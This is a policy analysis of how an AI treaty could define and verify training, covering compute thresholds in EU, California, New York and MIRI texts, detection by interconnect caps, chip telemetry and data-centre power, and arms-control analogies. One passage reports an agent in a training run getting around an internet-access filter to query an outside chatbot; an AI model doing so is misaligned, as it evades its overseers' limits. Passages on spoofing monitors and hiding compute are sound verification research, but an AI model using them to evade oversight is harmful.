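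Chen and colleagues' account of the project doesn't establish how many operations the run took, but the hardware formula gives a rough estimate. If all 368 chips ran for three weeks at 20 to 50% of their 16-bit peak, which is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the run took between 3 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The original model uses 17 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure the Commission's annex gives for two smaller models, the training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one-third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁴.

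On these assumptions, the run would exceed MIRI's limit on post-training but stay well under the Commission's one-third threshold. Each result suits the text's purpose, because the Commission wants to spare the many companies that adapt models for their own use, while MIRI wants to stop this kind of improvement.

### American definitions

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The EU's Act counts only floating-point operations, which leaves a small gap because some chips can do much of the same arithmetic with integers. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a company as soon as it starts training a model with the intention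 of using that much computation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only for models whose computation cost more than $100 million. A separate test addressed the gap in the EU's guidelines by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

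A cost threshold is easy to check against invoices, but the amount of computation needed to reach it changes with market prices. If the price of computation halves, a developer can use twice as much before reaching $100 million.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave unsupervised pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback as examples. The department was to set the technical thresholds later. It had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions.

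"Learns from data" is easier for a lawyer to read than "optimizes an AI's parameters", but it is less exact. A model that picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt also learns from data in the ordinary sense. The Commerce definition could cover this, though probably unintentionally, while the MIRI wording excludes it.

### The definitions side by side

| Text | Regulated act | Threshold | How computation adds up | Inference |
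|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Optimising a model's parameters | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | By run | Legal; no clear rule for inference that produces training data |
| Miotti's draft | Developing, possessing or using a system | Regulation above 10²¹ FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | No rule | Illegal with a model above the ban |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Putting a model on the market | 10²³ FLOP (general-purpose), 10²⁵ (systemic risk) | Over the model's whole development | Toward 10²⁵, counts if it produces private training data |
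| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model, or starting to | 10²⁶ operations | Original run plus later modifications | No rule |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or $5 million for distillation | No explicit rule | No rule |
| Commerce proposal | Renting out computing power for training | For the department to set | No rule | No rule |

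Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, says that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one do not cover inference. That is right about inference for users after a model's release, but the EU does count inference that produces private training data. Ansari considers the omission serious because a model can gain ability during use, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that tries repeatedly. The actual reduction in training compute surely varies by task.

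In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) agree that the link between pre-training and capability has weakened. They would still keep a threshold, mainly to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and would count all computation that directly contributes to weight updates, with specific exclusions. A threshold used this way can tolerate some errors because a regulator examines the models afterwards, but a ban involves no later review and so needs a more exact definition.

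In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it was pausing all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models. This wording was broader than the pause in training described in headlines, because it also covered tests and ordinary running whenever the model could use tools such as a web browser.

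The broader wording fits the incident because the agent caused trouble by acting on the outside world, which it could also have done in an evaluation with its weights fixed. A treaty meant to prevent more capable models can leave out inference, as MIRI's draft does, but a rule meant to prevent models from getting out of control during development would have to cover it. OpenAI could leave "defined broadly" unexplained because it was making a voluntary promise about its own models.

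## What an outside inspector can observe of training in a data centre

Two kinds of evidence could help an inspector tell whether a data centre is training models or only running them. The first is a built-in limit, which means the site lacks something that large-scale training needs, such as fast links between machines. The second is a signature, which usually accompanies training but isn't necessary for it, such as a regular rise and fall in power draw.

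In START's terms, a site with slow links has something like a functional difference, as does a bomber whose owner has removed the equipment for nuclear weapons. A rhythm in power use is closer to an external difference, like the fins on nuclear-capable B-52s. It is less dependable than the fins, though, because it is only a by-product of training and data centres have ordinary engineering reasons to get rid of it.

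### Why training needs fast links

A large training run uses many copies of the model. Each copy runs on its own group of chips and processes a different part of the batch, so the groups compute different gradients. The groups average their gradients before every weight update to keep the copies identical. Each weight has one gradient, so the data exchanged for each update is about as large as the model.

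During inference, copies of the model do not need to communicate with each other. Each one receives requests and sends answers as text, which amounts to very little data.

Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100 chips. With two bytes per gradient and 6.2 seconds per step, each group has to send

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

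and receive the same amount. A group of that size doing inference would read about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, this comes to

40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes/s = 85 kB/s

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as inference. The inference figure is extrapolated from a 16-chip system, because companies publish little about their large inference clusters, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the two to need similar amounts.

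### An experiment with four chips

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two nodes (server computers), each with two A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. They measured the traffic between the nodes while the chips trained language models or ran finished ones, and proposed capping it at 1 MB/s.

| Activity | Traffic between the nodes |
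|---|---|
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Loading a model before inference | Briefly above the cap |
| Training | About 1 to 3 GB/s |

Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because the chips spent longer computing each result.

A 1 MB/s cap would make training across the two nodes impractically slow. The larger of the two test models had 8 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 16 GB, and one exchange at that speed would take about four and a half hours. The test run had 400 steps, so without compression the exchanges alone would have taken more than ten weeks.

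The cap's effect on inference is less certain. The image service reached 700 kB/s while handling only one request every two seconds, so a busier one could exceed the 1 MB/s cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate that a 72-chip production system running DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 MB/s. Their cap suits their small cluster, but a treaty would need different limits for different group sizes and uses, and operators would have an incentive to argue for high ones.

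Loading a model is harder to accommodate, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 GB and would need 39 hours to transfer at 1 MB/s. One option is to permit occasional bursts of faster transfer. Another is to send the weights through a server that both sides trust, which would check that the model is permitted before passing it on. The trusted server is more work to set up, but inspectors could also use it to learn which model the site is running.

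Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because it is software on the owner's machines that records traffic and raises an alarm. In that form it detects a signature rather than imposing a built-in limit. A built-in limit would need slow network hardware that inspectors can examine, plus cameras and visits to check that nobody has added another link. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take less than two years to develop. They concede that a limit meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than networking equipment, which an owner can replace, just as the owner of the converted B-52s could reverse their conversion.

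A cap on links between groups of chips also doesn't prevent training inside a group. At full speed, 128 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in nine days and its ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Smaller groups would take longer, but they would also make it less efficient to run the largest models. The cap can therefore stop thousands of chips from working together on one model, but it can't enforce the draft's thresholds by itself.

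### Readings from the chips

If a site keeps its fast links, inspectors have to rely on signatures of training. The easiest source is the chips' own sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering, on nine GPU models. A classifier that learned from these runs correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second samples as training or not training.

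It also flagged about 3% of the samples that weren't training. At a site with 10,000 chips that only run inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment. An inspector would have to look for patterns across many chips and samples. These patterns are easier to find in a large run, which occupies thousands of chips at the same time.

The readings pass through software that the owner controls, so the result holds only if the owner can't alter them. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this requires tamper-resistant access to the counters, a signed channel to the inspector, and monitoring software that the owner can't replace. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip meters that count operations, for example, would take an estimated 18 months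 to four years to develop and then another four years to become widespread.

Inspectors could avoid that problem by using their own sensor outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. During the update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and its power draw dips.

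This is encouraging for a treaty that defines training as changing a model's weights, because changing the weights is what produces the signature. But the study covered one chip, and a large site has tens of thousands. Inspectors would have to fit a probe to each chip or rely on a sample.

Both classifiers needed examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on an H200 and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. With a small model on one chip, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training samples and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

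The method is useful only if the owner declares every kind of work in advance. If the reference recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor raises a false alarm whenever the chip does it, but this error is easy to notice. A corrupted recording is worse because the monitor can then miss training without any sign of failure. The method seems better suited to a company that serves the same few models every day than to a research cluster whose work keeps changing.

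### The rhythm of a whole data centre

A government that won't let foreign inspectors touch its chips might still accept a meter on the building's power supply. Training would show up on the meter as a regular rise and fall in power, because in ordinary training all the chips compute together, pause to exchange gradients, and then compute again. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply for training hardware, gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

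Inference has a less regular pattern. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), its power use follows users' daily and weekly habits, whereas training runs near full power for days or months. Researchers disagree on whether power drops or spikes during the exchange of gradients in training. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a paper on detecting the training pattern in grid operators' data, describes a brief spike. Either change would repeat with each step.

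Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm, which repeats about once a second. The rhythm drifts because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. In five-minute samples, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

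A day has 288 five-minute samples, so a 1% false alarm rate per sample would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Combining the samples from a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

All the power data in these tests is simulated. The training part comes from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which was built to study the stability of power grids and draws on published measurements. The inference part was written for these tests and has not been checked against a real facility. The false-alarm rate depends on how real inference behaves, so it is the less certain of the two figures.

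Kimpson and colleagues say their meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself. Inference can also be periodic, for example when some servers only process prompts under constant load, or when a company tests a model on a large batch of questions. A chip's power management can also produce a slow oscillation.

Some training has no visible rhythm in its power use. Large power swings can destabilise the grid and damage equipment, so operators have begun to smooth them out. At one data centre, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), a power smoother completely removed the pulses that training caused. An operator might install one without thinking about inspectors. A treaty that defined training by its power rhythm would miss this training and could cover some inference.

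Disguising training lowers most of the detection rates in these studies, in some tests to below half, but it usually also makes the training slower or less efficient.

### Measuring how much training took place

The MIRI draft permits small training runs and bans large ones, but both can produce the same pattern of activity. The pattern shows what kind of work a site is doing but reveals little about the total amount of computation, which is what a FLOP threshold limits.

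An inspector can't reliably work out how much computation a data centre has done from its total energy use, because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, which an outside meter can't measure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't rule out. On A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in the declared number format, so the record put no useful limit on hidden work.

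With all the additional restrictions in place, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the upper bound on the computation an operator could hide fell to 5.9% of capacity. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that share could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. A real operator might be unable to hide that much, but a power meter is still better suited to prompting questions about a site than to showing that it stayed below a threshold.

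### Training with less communication

Capping the links between groups of chips works only as long as training needs the groups to exchange data frequently. Researchers are reducing that need so that they can train one model across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. In DiLoCo, a prominent algorithm for this, each group trains by itself for many steps and then shares its accumulated changes with the others.

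Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between their nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the exchanges, which showed up as spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the proposed cap. But if the run took as long as the ordinary one, its average traffic was about 20 MB/s, only 20 times the cap, compared with some 2,000 times for ordinary training.

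Scher and Thiergart allowed for such methods when they suggested a cap on communication. They assumed that less frequent exchanges and compressed gradients could together cut communication by a factor of 10,000. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then need about 13 MB/s instead of 131 GB/s, which is still about 150 times what inference needs. Their cap of 125 kB/s is roughly 100 times too slow for efficient training even under those assumptions. They think the gap between training and inference is unlikely to close completely, but their numbers are rough, and a treaty would have to let the cap change as methods improve.

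In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the worse case, in which training across many sites becomes almost as efficient as training at one, and inspectors have to check small data centres as well as large ones. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort.

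### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

With low-communication training, every group of chips still performs backward passes and updates weights. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may do neither.

Some of the chips used in training generate the answers that the model will learn from. This takes only forward passes, so these chips have no gradients to exchange. In the earlier example from the EU's rules, where a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, generating the answers makes up more than three-quarters of the computation. If the developer divides the work among 1,000 equally fast chips, about 770 of them only generate text.

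A better sensor on those 770 chips wouldn't help, because they do the same work as chips that serve customers. The only difference is what happens to the text afterwards. The power rhythm would probably be weaker, because most of the site's chips would no longer be computing and exchanging gradients in step. The other 230 chips update weights, which a probe on their supply cables could in principle detect. A cap on links would hinder them only if they were split across more than one group.

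The cap might also slow the generating chips, which need fresh copies of the weights during training. Sending each copy transfers as much data as loading a model, so the slowdown depends largely on how often the developer has to send one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they warn that a cap may not work against it.

Scher and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that weight updates might become a small part of the computation used to develop a model. They were referring to synthetic training data, but reinforcement learning has the same effect, and developers now get much of their progress from post-training. The physical evidence is therefore weakest for a kind of training that is becoming more important.

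Inspectors could learn more from a network tap, which copies the data going into and out of a group of chips. They could then rerun a sample on a separate cluster to check that the declared model produced those outputs. This is much more intrusive than a cap on traffic, because it collects the content of the traffic and not only its volume. It also might not show whether the outputs later became training data. For that, inspectors would need the company's storage records and training logs, and probably interviews with its staff.

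## Which treaty drafting techniques carry over to AI training

Sensors can't distinguish chips that generate training data from chips that serve customers, so an AI treaty can't rely on sensors alone. It must also specify what owners have to declare and who has to explain unclear evidence. The table compares earlier treaties and two AI texts on the four questions from the first section.

| Case | Act or capability defined | What an outsider can observe | Who bears the burden of proof | How the definition changes |
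|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Named bombers, and future types that can do a heavy bomber's mission | External features, by satellite | The owner | A joint commission sets criteria for future types |
| START | Bombers with a range over 8,000 km or with nuclear cruise missiles | Features seen by satellite or during inspection | The owner of any large bomber | The two governments must agree |
| Nuclear safeguards | Possession of nuclear material, with closer checks from 20% enrichment | Samples, weights and records | The state, if material is missing | The IAEA sets working values that don't bind states |
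| Chemical Weapons Convention | Holding toxic chemicals without a permitted purpose | Samples, quantities and declared sites | In practice, the owner | About a year for the schedules; any party can block a change to Article II |
| ABM Treaty | Systems that counter strategic missiles, and tests "in an ABM mode" | Flight tests and radar sites | In practice, the accuser | Joint statements and amendments |
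| Test-ban treaty | Any nuclear explosion, left undefined | Shocks and radioactive traces | In practice, the accuser | There is no definition to change |
| MIRI draft | Computation that optimises a model's parameters | Chips, code and data at declared sites | The developer | Some changes take effect at once, but lapse after 30 days without American and Chinese approval |
| EU AI Act | Marketing a general-purpose model trained above a threshold | Mostly the company's own figures | The company | The Commission can update thresholds, with no set formula |

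Under both testing treaties, the accuser had to argue that a violation had occurred after the test was over, often with little evidence. A training run is also an event, although a large one lasts for weeks. Requiring the owner to explain what happened is therefore even more useful for training than it was for bombers, which inspectors could examine later.

Below, a technique carries over if it would do the same job for AI training as it did in its treaty. It is not enough that governments once agreed to it. Baker and colleagues similarly note that even solid proof that a developer used fewer than X operations would not show that a limit of X addresses the danger.

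### Defining the act by what it changes

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines production as the formation of a chemical through reaction, and its definition of a precursor covers production "by whatever method". This technique carries over to AI training, which a treaty can define by its result, a changed set of weights, whatever algorithm changed them.

An inspector who has earlier and later copies of a model's files can check whether its weights changed by comparing the files' hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file. The result is more certain than most facts about a chemical plant, because with a well-designed hash, changing even one weight gives a different code.

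A treaty definition that names today's technology would invite a dispute like the one over lasers under the ABM Treaty. Scher and colleagues add that a treaty covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to build AI by other methods. They concede that their own definition of AI may be too broad and could need refining to exclude spellcheckers. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a precursor is just as broad, but industry can tolerate it because most reporting duties apply only to listed chemicals or large quantities.

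A new hash shows that a model's weights changed but not why, since compressing a model to save memory changes them too. A treaty would still need the words "to improve its performance", or a list of exempt changes, and inspectors would find either harder to check than the change itself.

### Separate verbs for neighbouring acts

The Chemical Weapons Convention distinguishes producing a chemical from processing and consuming it. An AI treaty could use the same technique, with different verbs for training a model, generating data to train it, running it for users, compressing it and transferring its weights. Reinforcement learning uses large amounts of inference, and a separate verb for generating training data lets the treaty count that inference without treating ordinary chatbot use as training.

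Giving each site its own duty also helps when a company divides the work. If one site generates a million answers and another updates the weights, neither site's owner can say that the regulated act took place elsewhere.

The chemical activities that a treaty defines are easier to verify than AI training, because an inspector can sample what enters and leaves a vessel. Whether a model's answer goes to a customer or into a training set depends on what the company does later. An AI treaty can still require the company to declare where the answers go and treat a false declaration as a violation. Storage logs or a whistleblower could expose a false declaration.

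### The type rule works for models, not chips

Under SALT II, if a side had tested a missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. This rule would fail for chips because developers have trained models on all the common data-centre chips, so almost every inference site would count as a training site.

The type rule, which applies test results for one item to every item of the same type, carries over to AI with changes and works better for models than for missiles. Two missiles of one type could carry different numbers of warheads, but two copies of a weights file are identical, so if tests show that one copy can help someone build a weapon, every copy can.

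The main change concerns modified copies, because a few minutes of fine-tuning gives a model a new hash, and a rule limited to identical files would be trivial to evade. START set minimum differences in length, weight and diameter for a missile to count as a new type, but there is no comparable measure for when a modified model counts as a new one. A safer rule would apply the original model's test result to every model derived from it, until the owner of a derived model shows that it lacks the capability.

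Test results also depend on how the tester runs the model. Ansari points out that an ordinary model can become a powerful agent inside software that gives it tools and memory. The rule should therefore use the best result anyone has obtained with the model. This will sometimes overstate what a particular user can do with it, much as SALT II overcounted warheads.

### A presumption that the owner rebuts with a built-in difference

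Under START, a large bomber counted as a heavy bomber until its owner showed otherwise. SALT II let an owner remove an aircraft from the count by building in a visible difference that affected its function. An AI treaty could combine the two by presuming that any data centre above a certain size can train large models unless the owner has built in something that prevents it, such as slow links between groups of chips.

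*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Hickey (2024), concludes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart, so that later agreements can be verified. A presumption would give companies a reason to do this, because sites with the built-in difference would face fewer inspections.

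This technique carries over with changes, mainly because software is so easy to reverse. Restoring a converted B-52 takes parts, technicians and about $150,000. An operator could reverse a software setting that blocks training in minutes, on every chip at once. A site with 100,000 H100s could then perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in under three hours at full speed:

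10²⁴ / (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10,100 seconds

At 40% of full speed, it would take about seven hours. A monthly inspection would be far too late.

The treaty should therefore specify how long the built-in difference must take to undo, which New START did not do for bombers. This must exceed the time between inspections plus the time other governments need to respond. Replacing the network hardware in a large site might take long enough, but removing a password restriction would not.

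Ansari argues that hardware for verifying treaties should be tamper-evident, as in IAEA practice, because making it completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. An owner might be able to break a seal but couldn't hide that it was broken. This is a sensible standard for slow changes, but if breaking the seal permits a banned training run the same afternoon, the evidence has to reach inspectors immediately.

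Someone must also decide whether the owner has rebutted the presumption. A technical body with a deadline and published criteria would judge this better than the rival government, which had this role under START.

### Graded thresholds, and why FLOP limits loosen

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations at one quantity and inspections at a higher one. The MIRI draft similarly exempts small training runs, monitors medium ones and bans large ones. Graded thresholds carry over to AI training, but the numbers can't stay fixed because developers keep learning to get more from each FLOP. Uranium enriched to 20%, by contrast, has the same physical properties today as in 1955.

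Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found improvements of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training computation, F:

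C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, so that b stayed the same. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. The most capable models over time gave a Δb of 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor is

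exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, mostly because the exponent is sensitive to k. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of about 20, which Ho and colleagues are suspicious of. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The table shows what these rates would do to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP:

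| Yearly improvement | After two years, 10²⁴ FLOP does what this amount did at the start | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁶ did at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 81 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |

The parties could lower the limit every year, but they would soon reach the limits of inspection. If the limit had to fall by a factor of three each year, a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² within 4.2 years, and 16 H100s can perform that much computation in about a week. The permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, or in about 18 months if the factor were six.

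Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training. Without restrictions on research, they expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those computers. Restricting research might slow the loosening of the limit, but compliance would be much harder to verify than with a limit on chips.

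A formula that cuts the limit by a fixed percentage each year would also be a mistake, because progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the replacement of an older network design by the transformer, which most language models now use. The gains also depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year, but for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it might have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year.

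Runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP are too small to matter to a treaty, so this doesn't give the rate at 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP, but it suggests that a rate measured on the largest models may be wrong for the medium-sized runs a treaty would permit. Regular reviews based on tests of newly trained models, along with an emergency power for sudden advances, would be better than a formula.

Drafters should be careful about copying a review clause from the EU, because the EU's threshold has to rise over time, while a treaty meant to cap capability has to lower its threshold. The Commission wants to pick out the most advanced models, and the computation used for the largest ones has grown about fivefold a year. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues have recommended an EU threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

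### Cheap final steps

A limit can also fail because most of the work comes before it. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 2% of the separative work needed to produce weapons-grade material. Similarly, OpenAI's post-training of GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computation used in pre-training. This supports setting a lower limit for post-training than for pre-training, as in the MIRI draft.

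Unlike with uranium enrichment, inspectors can't calculate how much more work an AI model needs before it gains a dangerous capability. If they know the quantity of uranium and its current enrichment, they can use a short formula to calculate the work needed to reach 90%. With a model, a small additional training run might unlock the capability, or a run 100 times larger might fail to.

Unlike uranium enrichment, post-training does not use up its starting material. Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 1.5 kg enriched to 60%, whereas post-training a copy of a model leaves the original intact, so many groups can try different methods on the same model. A state can also reverse enrichment by diluting the uranium, but no one can reverse the post-training of copies that other people have already downloaded.

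The Iran nuclear deal limited centrifuges and the stockpile of enriched uranium because the final step to weapons-grade uranium takes relatively little work. A limit on the number of chips can serve the same purpose as the centrifuge limit. A stockpile limit makes little sense for model weights, because one copy is enough.

### Testing purpose against quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses quantity as a partial check on a claimed purpose, which works because peaceful and military uses of a chemical often need very different amounts.

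The technique fails as a general test for AI training. A company might train a large model to help with medicine, software and office work, and the same model might help with cyberattacks. Both uses benefit from greater general ability, so a large training run is consistent with either purpose. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, Scher (2025) similarly said that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, whereas nuclear weapons and nuclear power are easier to tell apart.

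Defining an activity by its purpose may work for narrow exceptions. The MIRI draft would let its technical body authorise, with oversight, activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ban threshold. If a company said it was training a driving system with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could check whether the data consisted of road scenes and whether similar systems had needed that much computation. If they found trillions of words of general text and computer code, the claim would fail.

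A developer claiming such an exception should have to show that its data and quantity fit the purpose. The exception also needs to limit later changes to the model, because someone could adapt a driving model for another purpose.

### Lists apart from the definition

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon separately from its schedules of chemicals, so the Novichok used in Salisbury was illegal before any schedule listed it. An AI treaty could likewise put a stable definition of training in its main text and leave FLOP limits, counting rules and approved methods to annexes, but its parties would have to amend the annexes much faster.

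Adding the Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took about a year and a half from the first proposals. In that time, a fixed FLOP limit would come to allow training runs equivalent to about 5 times as much compute if training efficiency tripled every year, and nearly 15 times as much if it rose sixfold every year. The chemical schedules don't loosen in this way, because the discovery of new agents doesn't make the listed ones more toxic.

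Scher and colleagues also list the permitted techniques instead of the forbidden ones. A new method is therefore prohibited for runs above 10²² FLOP until the technical body approves it, whereas a list of forbidden methods would always be out of date. Their approach avoids the publicity problem that the OPCW had with the Novichoks, because publicly listing a powerful training method as banned would reveal that it works.

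The drawback is that researchers would have to wait for approval even if their method made training safer or cheaper. The United States or China could also veto an addition in order to hold back the other's companies. A deadline for decisions, with written reasons for any refusal, would limit such vetoes without opening the list to unknown methods.

### Existing models and their copies

SALT II excluded the Tupolev-142 "in its current configuration", so the Soviet Union did not have to alter aircraft it already had. Drafters of an AI treaty face the same pressure, because companies and the public already use many models trained above any limit a strict treaty would set. They can use the same technique, but the exclusion should cover only running an existing model, not training it further.

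The exclusion is riskier for AI models than it was for aircraft because models can be copied. The Soviet Union had a limited number of Tupolev-142s, and satellites could photograph them. The weights of a large model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, and the owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others remain.

Sastry and colleagues (2024), who favour controls on hardware, compare chips with uranium. Hatz reports that they found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights, which they thought might undermine hardware controls. They also note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because chips aren't radioactive.

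A treaty has to stop a banned training run before it finishes. Inspectors can find traces of a chemical weapons programme and supervise the destruction of what remains, but if they discover a training run a month after it finishes, the weights may already be in several countries. This favours a duty to report a run before it starts, as in the MIRI draft, over one that begins when the developer sells the model.

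An exempt model can also become more useful through better tools or more computation per answer, so drafters would have to test a model's abilities before exempting it. The tests would have to cover whether the model could do much of the work of AI development, which Scher and colleagues treat as another reason to control inference. Their draft exempts models from 2025, but newer models may be too capable for the same exemption.

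Exempting old models is also politically difficult, because it preserves the lead of whoever trained the best ones. Pakistan raises this objection to a treaty that would not cover India's existing stock of fissile material. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) draw the same lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The problem is smaller for models with public weights, since anyone can use them, but a company's private models would still give its home country an advantage.

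### The case against compute thresholds

Critics argue that training compute, which FLOP thresholds measure, is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. Ansari summarises Hooker as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and can change direction. A small, well-trained model can be more dangerous than a large, poorly trained one.

Ansari lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold:

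- fine-tuning a smaller existing model
- reusing parts of existing models
- enlarging a model that someone has already trained
- using much more inference than usual

A treaty can cover most of these by adding up the computation over a model's whole history, including the parts it takes from other models. Extra inference is harder to cover because it adds nothing to the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make the whole approach unworkable.

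A treaty meant to last for decades shouldn't rely on extra inference ceasing to help at some point. The same paper notes that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference computation, but that was a limit of the techniques available in early 2025.

The paper's proposed fix is more useful. Alongside a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, it suggests a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Applying the same hundredfold gap to the MIRI draft would ban such models above 10²² FLOP, where its monitoring now begins. That would be a severe rule, and regulators would need a reliable way to tell which models it covers.

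Supporters also reply that thresholds were never meant to measure risk precisely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends them as an easy but imperfect way to pick out potentially dangerous systems for closer attention. Ansari agrees that they are useful for screening but can't be the whole regime. This defence works better for the EU's thresholds than for a ban, which involves no later review.

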